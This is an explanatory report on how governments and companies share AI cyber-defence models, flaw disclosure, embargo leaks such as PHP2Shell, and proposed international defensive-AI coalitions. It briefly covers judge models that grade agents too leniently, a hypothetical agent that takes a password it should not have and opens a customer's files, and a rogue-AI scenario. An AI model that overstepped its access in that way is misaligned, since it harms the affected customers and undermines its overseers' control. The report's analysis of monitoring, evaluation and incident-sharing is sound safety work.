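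Outsiders can check only part of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it would not release. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, which is some independent evidence of its strength. But these tests measure how well a model attacks networks, so they do not settle whether it is better at finding flaws.

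After five months, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public lists of findings. One list had 70 standard identifiers for publicly known flaws and another had 82, both far below the 421 repairs Anthropic claimed. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, which could explain much of that gap but not why the two lists disagree. VulnCheck suspected careless record-keeping but still considered such AI tools very useful for finding flaws.

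### Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has several levels of access. VPN Central's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster* describes them as they stood with the GPT-5.5 models. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, while verified defenders could use it to review code and analyse malicious software. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialists who attack systems with the owner's permission. OpenAI pairs the more permissive tools with stricter identity checks, limits on the scope of the work, and oversight. Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals it received by enrolling in advance.

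In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*). The money makes access cheaper for organisations that OpenAI approves, but does not help those that OpenAI turns down.

Daybreak also has an open-source arm, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), in which engineers review the models' findings before maintainers see them. This spares the volunteers some work on false reports. Trail of Bits, which runs the work with OpenAI, lists 2,036 reports across 70 codebases in its public tally, *Issues found*. Of these, 466 (23%) had led to a finished repair and another 213 to a repair awaiting approval, but most still had no repair.

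NATO is the best-known user. Its Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's security models and has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. Libero's *OpenAI entra nella difesa informatica della Nato* points out that this figure measures the amount of work the models did, not its quality. NATO and OpenAI have also not made clear which networks the work covers, how they handle the data or what NATO pays. The agency's head, Dylan Browne, said in Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) that studying this consumption would help the agency compare competing products, so NATO may not have settled on one supplier.

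Two European bodies have published more informative results. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models, including OpenAI's. The models flagged 220 potential problems. Maintainers had assessed 88 of them and confirmed 84 of those, or 95%. The rate could fall if maintainers began with the clearest cases, but even if the other 132 all proved false, 38% of the flagged problems would be real. The results combine several models, so it is unknown how many of the confirmed problems OpenAI's models found.

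CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the search and tested the findings on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen.

| Result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|
| Glasswing partners: more than 10,000 serious flaws | The supplier, Anthropic, from its partners' findings |
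| Glasswing's open-source scan: 91% of checked flaws real | The supplier, mostly from checks by outside firms |
| Patch the Planet: 466 finished repairs | Trail of Bits, the supplier's partner |
| NATO: up to 300 billion tokens a month | The supplier, OpenAI |
| ENISA and CERT-EU: 84 of 88 assessed problems confirmed | The users, from maintainers' verdicts |
| CERT Polska: six flaws in RouterOS | The user; the manufacturer released repairs |

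The users' figures deserve the most confidence, because the people who confirmed the flaws were not selling the model. They are also the smallest.

### Delayed and interrupted access

ENISA got access to OpenAI's models in July 2026 after months of requests, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. Anthropic offered it access in late May after EU lobbying, and the two sides then argued for months over what the access would include. The European Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. A Bloomberg story, published by Business Standard as *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), adds that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an unnamed source, Britain's AI institute did not get it either, although the institute had been among the first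 bodies outside America to test the original model.

The American government caused part of the delay. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department imposed an export control on national security grounds on 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and foreign institutions' access stayed uncertain even after the government eased its restrictions.

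Neither company appears to have refused the EU outright, but a long delay can remove much of the value of early access for a defender. ENISA got Mythos 5 about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues estimate that open-weight models comparable to Mythos Preview became available to anyone at roughly the same time. ENISA still gained something, since Mythos 5 is a later model, but it had missed most of the period when only defenders had models of Mythos Preview's class.

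### Coordinated disclosure and the PHP leak

In coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainer. The maintainer reproduces the flaw, agrees a publication date with the finder and writes a repair. If other companies distribute the software, the maintainer often sends them the repair early under an embargo, which means they promise to keep it secret until the agreed time. They all then publish at once. Anthropic's 90-day limit is the usual one in the software industry.

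The agreed dates depend on trust. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that GitHub's form for private reports has no field for an embargo date, so the finder and the maintainer must track it themselves. Participants often mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify who may receive the information. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* stresses that the process is not legally binding and works only because the participants want it to.

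In October 2026 an embargo failed on PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. Together the flaws could let an attacker take over a server without a password. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* traces the problem to 2024, when a developer noticed signs of one flaw. Nobody had found a way to exploit it at the time, and the developers could not agree on a repair. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day, and two weeks later another company, Wiz, found a second way to break in. The PHP team made the repair its top priority and planned to publish on 22 October.

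The table combines @IT's account with Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, which reports what Amazon saw on decoy servers it runs to attract attackers.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread online, without technical details |
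| 20 October, evening | Calif accidentally posts a video of the attack working; copies survive its deletion |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys start to record attack code from several sources |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that had received the repair early, publishes repaired software |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the official repair, a day ahead of the original plan |

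None of the known leaks seems to have been malicious. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, a consultant who posted the identification numbers on a forum said that a contact had reported there was no embargo, and that the contact had heard this from someone else. The information had passed through at least two people, and the embargo was lost along the way. Chainguard acted deliberately, and its chief executive said he had consulted other researchers and released the fix to everyone, not just customers.

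The PHP team objected that Chainguard had let attackers study the repair before most users could install it. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that attackers can find the flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old one. Even a filter that blocks the attack can reveal it, because outsiders can send requests and see which ones the filter stops. Fastly has an interest in criticising the companies that responded early, because it competes with them, but the technique is well established.

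Cloudflare's chief executive counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and later millions. The Metropolitan Police in London, Dutch government services and others took websites offline. Yet three weeks later ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the attack was harder to carry out on real systems than in a demonstration. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) later reported dozens of compromised firewalls and a breach of a network affiliated with the US government. More than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched on 19 November, so the lost day mattered much less to their owners than the month that followed.

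The attempt on 17 October came three days before the public leak. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Someone may have leaked them privately, or the attacker may have found them independently, as Calif and OpenAI both had. In the second case, a perfect embargo would not have prevented the attempt.

A coalition that shares secrets among many members would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of letting it slip. The chance that it gets out is about 10% with ten people, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, and real leaks are not independent, but the risk clearly grows with the number of people who know. The PHP case shows that this number can be larger than the official list of recipients suggests, since recipients talk to others.

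A coalition could limit the damage from leaks by telling most recipients as late as possible, attaching the embargo to every copy of the message, and preparing to publish at an hour's notice. These measures suit a software flaw better than a misuse detector, because a flaw has to stay secret only until users install the fix, whereas a detector becomes more likely to leak the longer people use it.

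### Tiered release of DNA-screening research

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) describes a gap in the screening of DNA orders. Microsoft researchers and their partners used openly available AI design software to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, then tested whether screening programs would recognise the resulting sequences. The programs missed many. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so they could only estimate which would still have worked.

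The researchers began with coordinated disclosure, telling the makers of screening software about the problem in confidence and working with them on improvements. After the updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the sequences that seemed most likely to work. The paper appeared only after that. The researchers still had to decide what to do with the data. Others would need it to check the result or build better screening, but it could also help someone get a dangerous order past a supplier.

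The researchers handed the decision to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) explains the procedure:

1. A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their institution and their purpose.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant has a legitimate need.
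3. An approved applicant signs an agreement on how they will use the material, including a promise not to pass it on.
4. IBBIS releases the material for the level of access that the committee has approved.

The levels depend on how dangerous the material could be, ranging from low-risk summaries through sensitive data to the software that produced the redesigned sequences. Anyone can read the paper's general method and overall results, but not the sequences or the full software. Microsoft funded IBBIS to keep the service running. The rules allow IBBIS to lift restrictions later, or to hand the material to another trusted body if it closes.

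The main advantage is that Microsoft does not decide who gets access, so it cannot refuse a competitor or a critic. The separation is incomplete, since Microsoft pays for the service and Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, works at IBBIS. It is still greater than in Glasswing or Daybreak, where the company that sells the model also chooses who may use it.

Withholding the data also has limits. The design software was public, so a skilled group could produce similar sequences of its own. Counterfactual possession, in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, is fairly high for experts and low for everyone else, so the restriction mainly keeps ready-made sequences from people who could not have designed them. Approved researchers also receive a copy of the data. If they breach the agreement, IBBIS can refuse them further access, but it cannot take the data back.

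### Choosing between the arrangements

| | Vetted access | Coordinated disclosure | Tiered release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate after approval, but approval can take months | Weeks or months, until a repair is ready | The paper is available at once; the data require a review |
| What can leak | What the model finds, or a member's login | The existence of the flaw, a demonstration or the repair | Data and software that approved users hold |
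| Who is likely to miss out | Small organisations and foreigners | Users whose suppliers do not get early notice | Researchers without a recognised institution |
| Who can refuse | The provider and its government | The finder and the maintainer | The committee |

Vetted access has the lowest risk of leaks because the provider keeps the weights, though members can still leak what they find. The provider's control also makes vetted access the easiest arrangement to interrupt, since a government can cut off every foreign user by ordering one company to do it. A single order could not remove repairs that users had already installed or data that researchers in other countries already held.

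Coordinated disclosure is ultimately the fairest approach because everyone gets the repair, but it is unfair at first because large distributors and security companies hear about flaws before others. OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, argues that the newer commercial programmes are eroding even the eventual fairness. They limit the models to verified users, and some also limit repairs to subscribers or members. A taxpayer-funded coalition could prevent such limits on repairs by requiring members to publish every one.

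Tiered release suits material that stays dangerous after publication and that few people need. It would work poorly for a tool that hospitals use every day, because a committee cannot review thousands of applications quickly. A coalition might therefore host its flaw-finding model for vetted users, report the flaws to maintainers under short embargoes, and have an outside committee decide who can access a small set of sensitive data.

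The European Commission wants to make vetted access less dependent on each company's choices. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that the Commission will work with ENISA on a "European blueprint" setting out conditions for access by public and private organisations. The Commission also plans an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity, which should be operating in 2027. The blueprint could make selection fairer and more predictable, but it could not oblige a foreign government to allow exports. The plan's text on the Council of the EU's website acknowledges that the most advanced capabilities are mainly developed outside the Union. Vincent Strubel, head of France's cybersecurity agency, told Clubic in June that European certification rules can protect a cloud service from a foreign "kill switch" but cannot guarantee access to a technology whose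 export a government has blocked. He concluded that Europe needs its own alternatives, without trying to be self-sufficient in everything.

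## Which coalitions exist, and what have they produced?

Countries that do not want to depend on a foreign supplier could build defensive AI together, and several international groups already work on AI security or safety. Four criteria help show how close each group comes to joint development: whether its members share a budget, whether each member has agreed to do a particular job, whether the group has made something others can use, and whether members from several countries have a real say in its decisions. A group could meet all four without building any defensive AI, so what it makes also matters.

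### The international network of AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that test AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a British government press release, they renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in 2025 and made the UK its coordinator. The new name fits the network's current focus on the science of measuring what AI systems can do.

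Members have run three joint tests. The third tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The network published the results in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other half covered hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes who did what and names every member except the United States as a participant.

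| Member | Fraud and leaks | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the work and labelled the English data | No named task |
| United Kingdom | No named task | Led the work and ran tests |
| European Union | No named task | Ran tests and analysed records of the agents' actions |
| Australia | Checked Singapore's labels, added measures, translated | Ran tests and analysed records |
| France | Wrote new tasks and tools, varied the test settings, translated | No named task |
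| Kenya | Wrote new tasks and tools, translated | Analysed records |
| South Korea | Checked labels, varied the test settings, translated | Analysed records |
| Japan | Checked labels, translated | No named task |
| Canada | Translated | Analysed records |

For fraud and leaks, the institutes tested two models on about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools. They used nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and human reviewers from the participating countries checked those judgements. Translation was harder than for a chatbot test because the institutes also had to decide which parts of each tool, such as its name, to translate.

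The agents passed about 40% of the safety tests in English, slightly more than in the other languages overall, though not for every model or type of risk. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise that tested models in conversation, the highest pass rates were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is only rough evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

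The judge models disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. This is a warning for anyone building defensive AI, because some defences also use one model to judge what another has done.

To test hacking ability, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models on two public sets of exercises, Cybench and Intercode. They started from identical settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit barely increased the number of successes. Making the models' output more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Both models encountered faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what they could do. A government relying on such a score might wrongly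 conclude that a model was too weak to be dangerous.

The exercise shows that countries can do some work more easily together, since few institutes could check answers in nine languages on their own. But UK AISI identifies the models only by letters, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the tests. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the members' 2025 discussions in San Diego, they agree that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to replicate the results. They did not settle what evaluators should keep private.

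According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons or hacking and successful ways around a model's safeguards. One reason is to prevent misuse. The other is that developers' models might learn the answers from published test questions, and a high score would then mean little. This second reason applies even to tests that wouldn't help an attacker.

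The network finished its first guide to good practice around the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best and keep records. It should help a coalition judge defensive AI, but the network has not built any defensive AI itself.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of pooled funding. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched it in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded more than £27 million to more than 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. Researchers can also get computing power and advice from the institute's staff.

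The funders include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and several philanthropic organisations. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that the first 60 projects came from eight countries, and puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI gives its contribution as $7.5 million, which implies a total of about $36 million, far less than the hundreds of millions it costs to develop one leading model. That can pay for many small studies but not for a defender of the kind Bengio described.

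The fund's future is also uncertain. Government Technology expected a second round in the summer of 2026, but a similar programme is now unlikely that year, according to the project's website. The institute plans other academic grants.

The project's main web page does not explain whether researchers must publish their results, who owns them, or how the funders share decisions. These terms matter because private funders may also invest in commercialising the research, which would give some researchers a reason to withhold results. Bengio's 2023 exception for safety methods would probably cover most of this work. A coalition that wanted open results would do better to make publication a condition of the grant, except for dangerous details.

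### The Coalition for Secure AI

Technology companies have formed their own groups, including the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which Google announced in July 2024. Its founding members included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) lists three areas of work: checking where AI software comes from, helping defenders prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and managing security risks. CoSAI later added a fourth, the secure design of agents. By its first anniversary it had more than 45 partner organisations, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025).

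CoSAI belongs to OASIS Open, a standards organisation, and companies sponsor it. It has a governing board and a technical steering committee, and its members work in groups with defined subjects. This gives it more structure than the network of institutes, but it mainly produces documents.

CoSAI (2026) lists six publications between September 2025 and May 2026. One explains how to sign AI models cryptographically so that users can detect tampering. Others cover how to respond to an attack on an AI system, control what agents may access, and divide responsibility for a system's security among companies. The signing and incident guides are free on GitHub (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks*, 2025). Publishing such guidance is an easy decision because an attacker learns little from advice to sign files, while a small company may not have known how to do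 it.

CoSAI's stated mission also includes collaborating on research and product development. So far it has mostly published frameworks and guidance that members can apply to their own products. These can improve security a great deal, but each company still has to build its own defences.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance focuses more on software. NVIDIA launched it in July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, which NVIDIA presented as proof that defenders need models they can run themselves. The partners include Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, and companies outside the United States such as Mistral in France, Siemens in Germany, Samsung in South Korea and Infosys in India. The alliance had more than 120 partners by early August. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined when The Stack reported on it in September. Governments may join, but the founding partners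 were companies and open-source organisations.

Members have contributed many tools. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes these among others:

| Contributor | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | OpenShell | Limits what an agent can see and do |
| Amazon | Cedar | Lets a company write exact rules for what an agent may access |
| Capital One | VulnHunter | Helps secure program code |
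| Mistral | Shieldstral | Classifies unsafe material; the weights are open |
| Uber | Parts of its ADR system | Reconstruct what an agent did and why, to help detect attacks |

Uber's system handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day inside the company, so at least some of the contributions have had serious use. But individual companies built most of these tools, and some are older than the alliance. Microsoft released PyRIT, a program for testing AI systems with simulated attacks, two years earlier. The shared catalogue is therefore weaker evidence of joint development than the number of tools suggests. It can still save defenders time, and one company may fix a fault in another's code.

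#### The August guidelines

In August some members proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a set of rules for sharing information about security incidents. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat contributed to the first draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE with NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety.

Suppose a company's agent obtains a password it should not have and opens a customer's files. The company would report this in confidence to SAFE, which would warn others affected and look for the control that had failed. If the same failure recurred elsewhere, SAFE could publish a test or a detection rule for it without releasing the details of each incident. Even an alliance founded to promote openness therefore expects to keep some information secret, much as Canada's institute recommends for test results.

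Such an exchange would fill a gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a review for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The countries were also notably weak at exchanging information across borders and holding joint exercises. The review used public information, so it may have missed private channels between governments.

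SAFE was still a draft open for comment in September, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. Its success would depend on companies trusting it with embarrassing reports that might interest their competitors. The draft therefore calls for independent governance, so that no single supplier controls the findings.

#### What the alliance asks of regulators

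In its launch announcement, NVIDIA asked regulators to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It argued that blanket restrictions would weaken defenders and leave them dependent on a few closed providers. It also asked governments and companies to pay for shared infrastructure, including datasets, attack simulators and testing tools.

The label is too broad, because ARTEX was also an open security tool and attackers used it widely. NVIDIA acknowledges that people can misuse open models but argues that closing the weights does not stop determined attackers. That may be true of a state agency, but not of less capable attackers.

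The argument against blanket restrictions is stronger, and it is compatible with the independent evaluation that Zelikow and colleagues wanted before release. NVIDIA itself says openness should come with rigorous evaluation. A regulator could require evaluation and still allow most defensive models to be open.

#### Developments since the launch

NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) thought it troubling for one company to direct such a group and expected the move to make others more willing to contribute. New members have kept joining, including the software company GitLab in October. On joining, GitLab wrote in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it did not see open and closed models as opposites.

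The most important result so far is Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that came out on 1 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA developed it with Microsoft and other alliance partners, including Cisco, Hugging Face and Scale AI. It contains shared definitions of risks, tests for them, and further training to reduce the weaknesses the tests reveal. The testing company Artificial Analysis already uses the definitions in a public safety ranking, which also checks whether stronger safeguards make a model refuse legitimate requests. The tools are free on GitHub. They are too new for anyone to know how much they help.

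Model Risk Bench is good evidence that members can build something together. It also shows NVIDIA's influence, since NVIDIA led the work and announced it at its own conference. NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If it does, two of the five companies that drafted SAFE will have the same owner, and the independent governance in the draft will matter more.

NVIDIA runs a separate group, the Nemotron Coalition, in which security companies contribute data and expertise to make its open models better at cybersecurity. This is closer to developing a defensive model jointly, but the models are NVIDIA's and the stated aim is to strengthen American models.

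### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August more than 100 companies and organisations called for a worldwide "surge" in cyber defence. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, banks and security companies (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). TechInformed later counted more than 150 signatories, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that defenders have limited time before AI-assisted attacks become far more common and sophisticated. It asks governments to fund essential services that cannot afford to protect themselves, and AI companies to provide access to models, training and "significant funding". It also asks security companies to measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how fast they contain attacks and whether repairs work. Those would be better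 measures than the number of flaws found.

However, the letter includes no sums of money and no particular job for any signatory, so nobody could later show that a company had broken its promise. OpenAI's subsidies for Daybreak followed in September, but that was one company's decision about its own product. Companies have been more specific elsewhere. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants from several organisations for open-source security, and Amazon Web Services specified its own additional contribution of $2.5 million.

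The letter and the alliance take different positions on openness, though both want more defenders to have capable AI.

| Question | August letter | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| How should defenders get capable models? | Trusted access programmes and "responsible model access" | Open models that they can run and change, alongside closed ones |
| What should organisations share? | Tools, practical knowledge and tested repairs | Tools, models, weights and research |
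| What may stay private? | Newly found flaws, through private disclosure | Reports of individual incidents |
| What should governments do about open models? | No position | Avoid blanket restrictions and invest in open tools |

The letter does not mention open-weight models, which probably helped companies with opposing interests to sign it. Microsoft, Amazon, CrowdStrike, Visa and Hugging Face support both efforts. This is consistent, because a company can share a repair with everyone while disagreeing with other companies about whether to publish the model that found the flaw. A coalition could also start by sharing repairs and leave the harder decision about publishing weights until later.

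### Which groups develop defensive AI together?

| Group | Common money | Named duties | Shared products | Say for members from several countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network | No common fund announced | Yes, in joint tests | Test methods and guidance | Yes, governments lead and carry out the work |
| Alignment Project | Yes, more than £27 million | Researchers have funded projects | Research | Public bodies from three countries fund it alongside companies and philanthropic organisations; their powers are unclear |
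| Coalition for Secure AI | Company sponsorship | Working groups with set subjects | Security guidance | Companies, through its board and committees |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | No common development budget announced | Mostly voluntary contributions | Software and draft guidelines | Companies from several countries; voting power is unclear |
| August letter | No | No | Only the letter | Signatories endorse a text |

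The Open Secure AI Alliance comes closest to joint development of defensive AI, mainly because of Model Risk Bench. Most of its other products are tools that members built separately and then shared. Members of the international network carry out tests together, which counts as collaboration as Bucknall and colleagues use the word, but the network develops ways to measure AI rather than defences. The Alignment Project funds research that could lead to defences. CoSAI mainly exchanges expertise, and the August letter states a position.

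No group yet combines government members, a shared budget and a common engineering team. The network has governments but no announced fund, the Alignment Project has money but divides it among separate research projects, and the alliance has engineers but no government among its founders. NATO's institutions already use AI for defence together, but as customers of OpenAI.

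## How could an international coalition be organised?

A coalition that builds defensive AI jointly needs an engineering team that answers to several governments, and no existing group has one. Four proposals for organising such a team differ over who employs the researchers, who holds the secrets and how members reach decisions. Two of them, one by Bengio and one by Zelikow and colleagues, are specifically about defence. The other two concern advanced AI of any kind, so a defensive coalition would have to adapt them.

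### A network of independent laboratories

In the network Bengio proposed in 2023, non-profit laboratories would do the work. The governments of several democracies would pay for most of it but would not run the laboratories. An umbrella organisation would set common rules and safety standards, and might also pool computing power and part of the money. The laboratories would share what they learned with one another, and the member countries' security services and AI agencies would help put the defences into use. The umbrella organisation would also work with a body representing all countries, perhaps linked to the United Nations, to keep a few rich countries from ending up with all the power.

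The rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI to gain military or economic dominance. Bengio thinks both companies and governments would otherwise be tempted to seek it. Because its investors expect growing revenue, a company would keep important discoveries from competitors and might take risks with safety. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. A government might turn the technology against other countries' economies or against its opponents at home. Bengio therefore wants democracies to negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out such aims.

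He wants more than one laboratory for three reasons. If a single democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then stopped being a democracy, everyone would be in danger, whereas in a network the other members would still have comparable AI. Research also benefits when groups try different approaches and compete a little. Finally, because computer viruses cross borders, several governments may have to install a defence before it works, and they would probably be more willing to install it if their own researchers had helped to build it.

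The main objection to spreading the work across several laboratories is that secrets become harder to keep. Suppose each of five laboratories has an independent 5% chance per year of having its secrets stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 23%. If each also has an independent 5% chance per year of failing completely, the chance that all five fail in the same year is about one in three million. These numbers are invented, and laboratories that share their work would also share some mistakes, so they would fail together more often than this. Even so, adding laboratories makes a total failure much less likely, though it makes leaks more likely.

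The laboratories could reduce the damage from leaks by sharing warnings and test results freely but sharing model weights only when another laboratory needs them. But this would weaken one of Bengio's arguments, because if one laboratory's AI went rogue, the others could be sure of having equally capable systems only if they had shared nearly everything.

### How Bengio's view has developed

Two years later, Bengio co-authored a broader plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025). It proposed a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have considerable AI talent and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Bengio was one of 29 authors and not the lead drafter, so the plan may not match his views in every detail.

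The United States then had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. Abecassis and colleagues argue that other countries must either depend on foreign AI, which the supplier can cut off, or use less AI and fall behind. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models, an early example of such a cut-off.

This partnership would build advanced general-purpose models as well as defences. It would have a few core facilities, rather than one in each member state, because top researchers need to work in large enough groups. Its leaders could act quickly without waiting for every member to agree. The founding members would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

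Abecassis and colleagues also expect the partnership to make members' economies more competitive and their armed forces stronger. Bengio's 2023 rule against seeking military dominance allows this, since a country can become stronger without dominating others. But governments that joined to strengthen their armed forces would probably resist strict enforcement of the rule.

The plan's evidence on talent also has a weakness. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left long ago for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to return.

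In a December 2025 essay, Bengio argued that societies must manage transformative AI as a global public good. In slides from the same year, he said that market forces and national competition could not manage human-level AI on their own. He called for treaties, similar to past efforts to prevent nuclear war, with software and hardware to verify that countries comply. He had already wanted a link to a global body in 2023, so this is mostly a change of emphasis, from defending against a rogue AI to governing the technology that could produce one.

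He is not certain that joint development would work. According to Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 66* (2026), he acknowledged the difficulty but said countries should at least try, if only to practise governing powerful AI together.

### Widening circles

Zelikow and colleagues would start with a small core and surround it with larger, less secretive groups. The core would grow out of the existing cooperation agreement between the American and British AI institutes. It would study what hostile people and governments could do with the most advanced AI, then develop countermeasures. This would probably include training models to do serious harm, to learn how to recognise and stop such models. Other allies could join if they were "ready, willing, and able". Canada, Australia and New Zealand would not qualify just because they already share intelligence with the United States and Britain.

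Zelikow and colleagues propose that private companies do most of the work because, in their view, public institutions have no prospect of matching the companies' money, staff and experience. The government institutes would act as intermediaries. They would direct the research, protect each company's trade secrets from its competitors and stay separate from the regulators.

In the United States, the president could use the Defense Production Act to make companies take part, or to give the project first claim on advanced chips. Zelikow and colleagues prefer contracts that let companies prosper. In return, companies that received special support would not be allowed to use it to gain an unfair advantage over competitors.

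A group of countries that supply AI hardware would surround the core. The main suppliers outside China are the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Leading AI producers could share the benefits of safe AI with countries that agree to regulate their own AI activities, and enforce the deal by restricting chip exports. This arrangement resembles President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace plan, which offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up military uses. Zelikow and colleagues think the idea is worth considering but do not endorse it.

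The widest circle would be scientific. Its model is the panel behind the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which includes China.

Countries outside the core would have reason to object. The Netherlands, for example, makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips, yet it might have no access to the core's findings on new threats. Zelikow and colleagues reply that the core could expand, and that its work would produce guidance and eventually standards for everyone. That answer is reasonable for slow problems, such as how to test a model, but less convincing for an attack already under way, because guidance usually comes afterwards.

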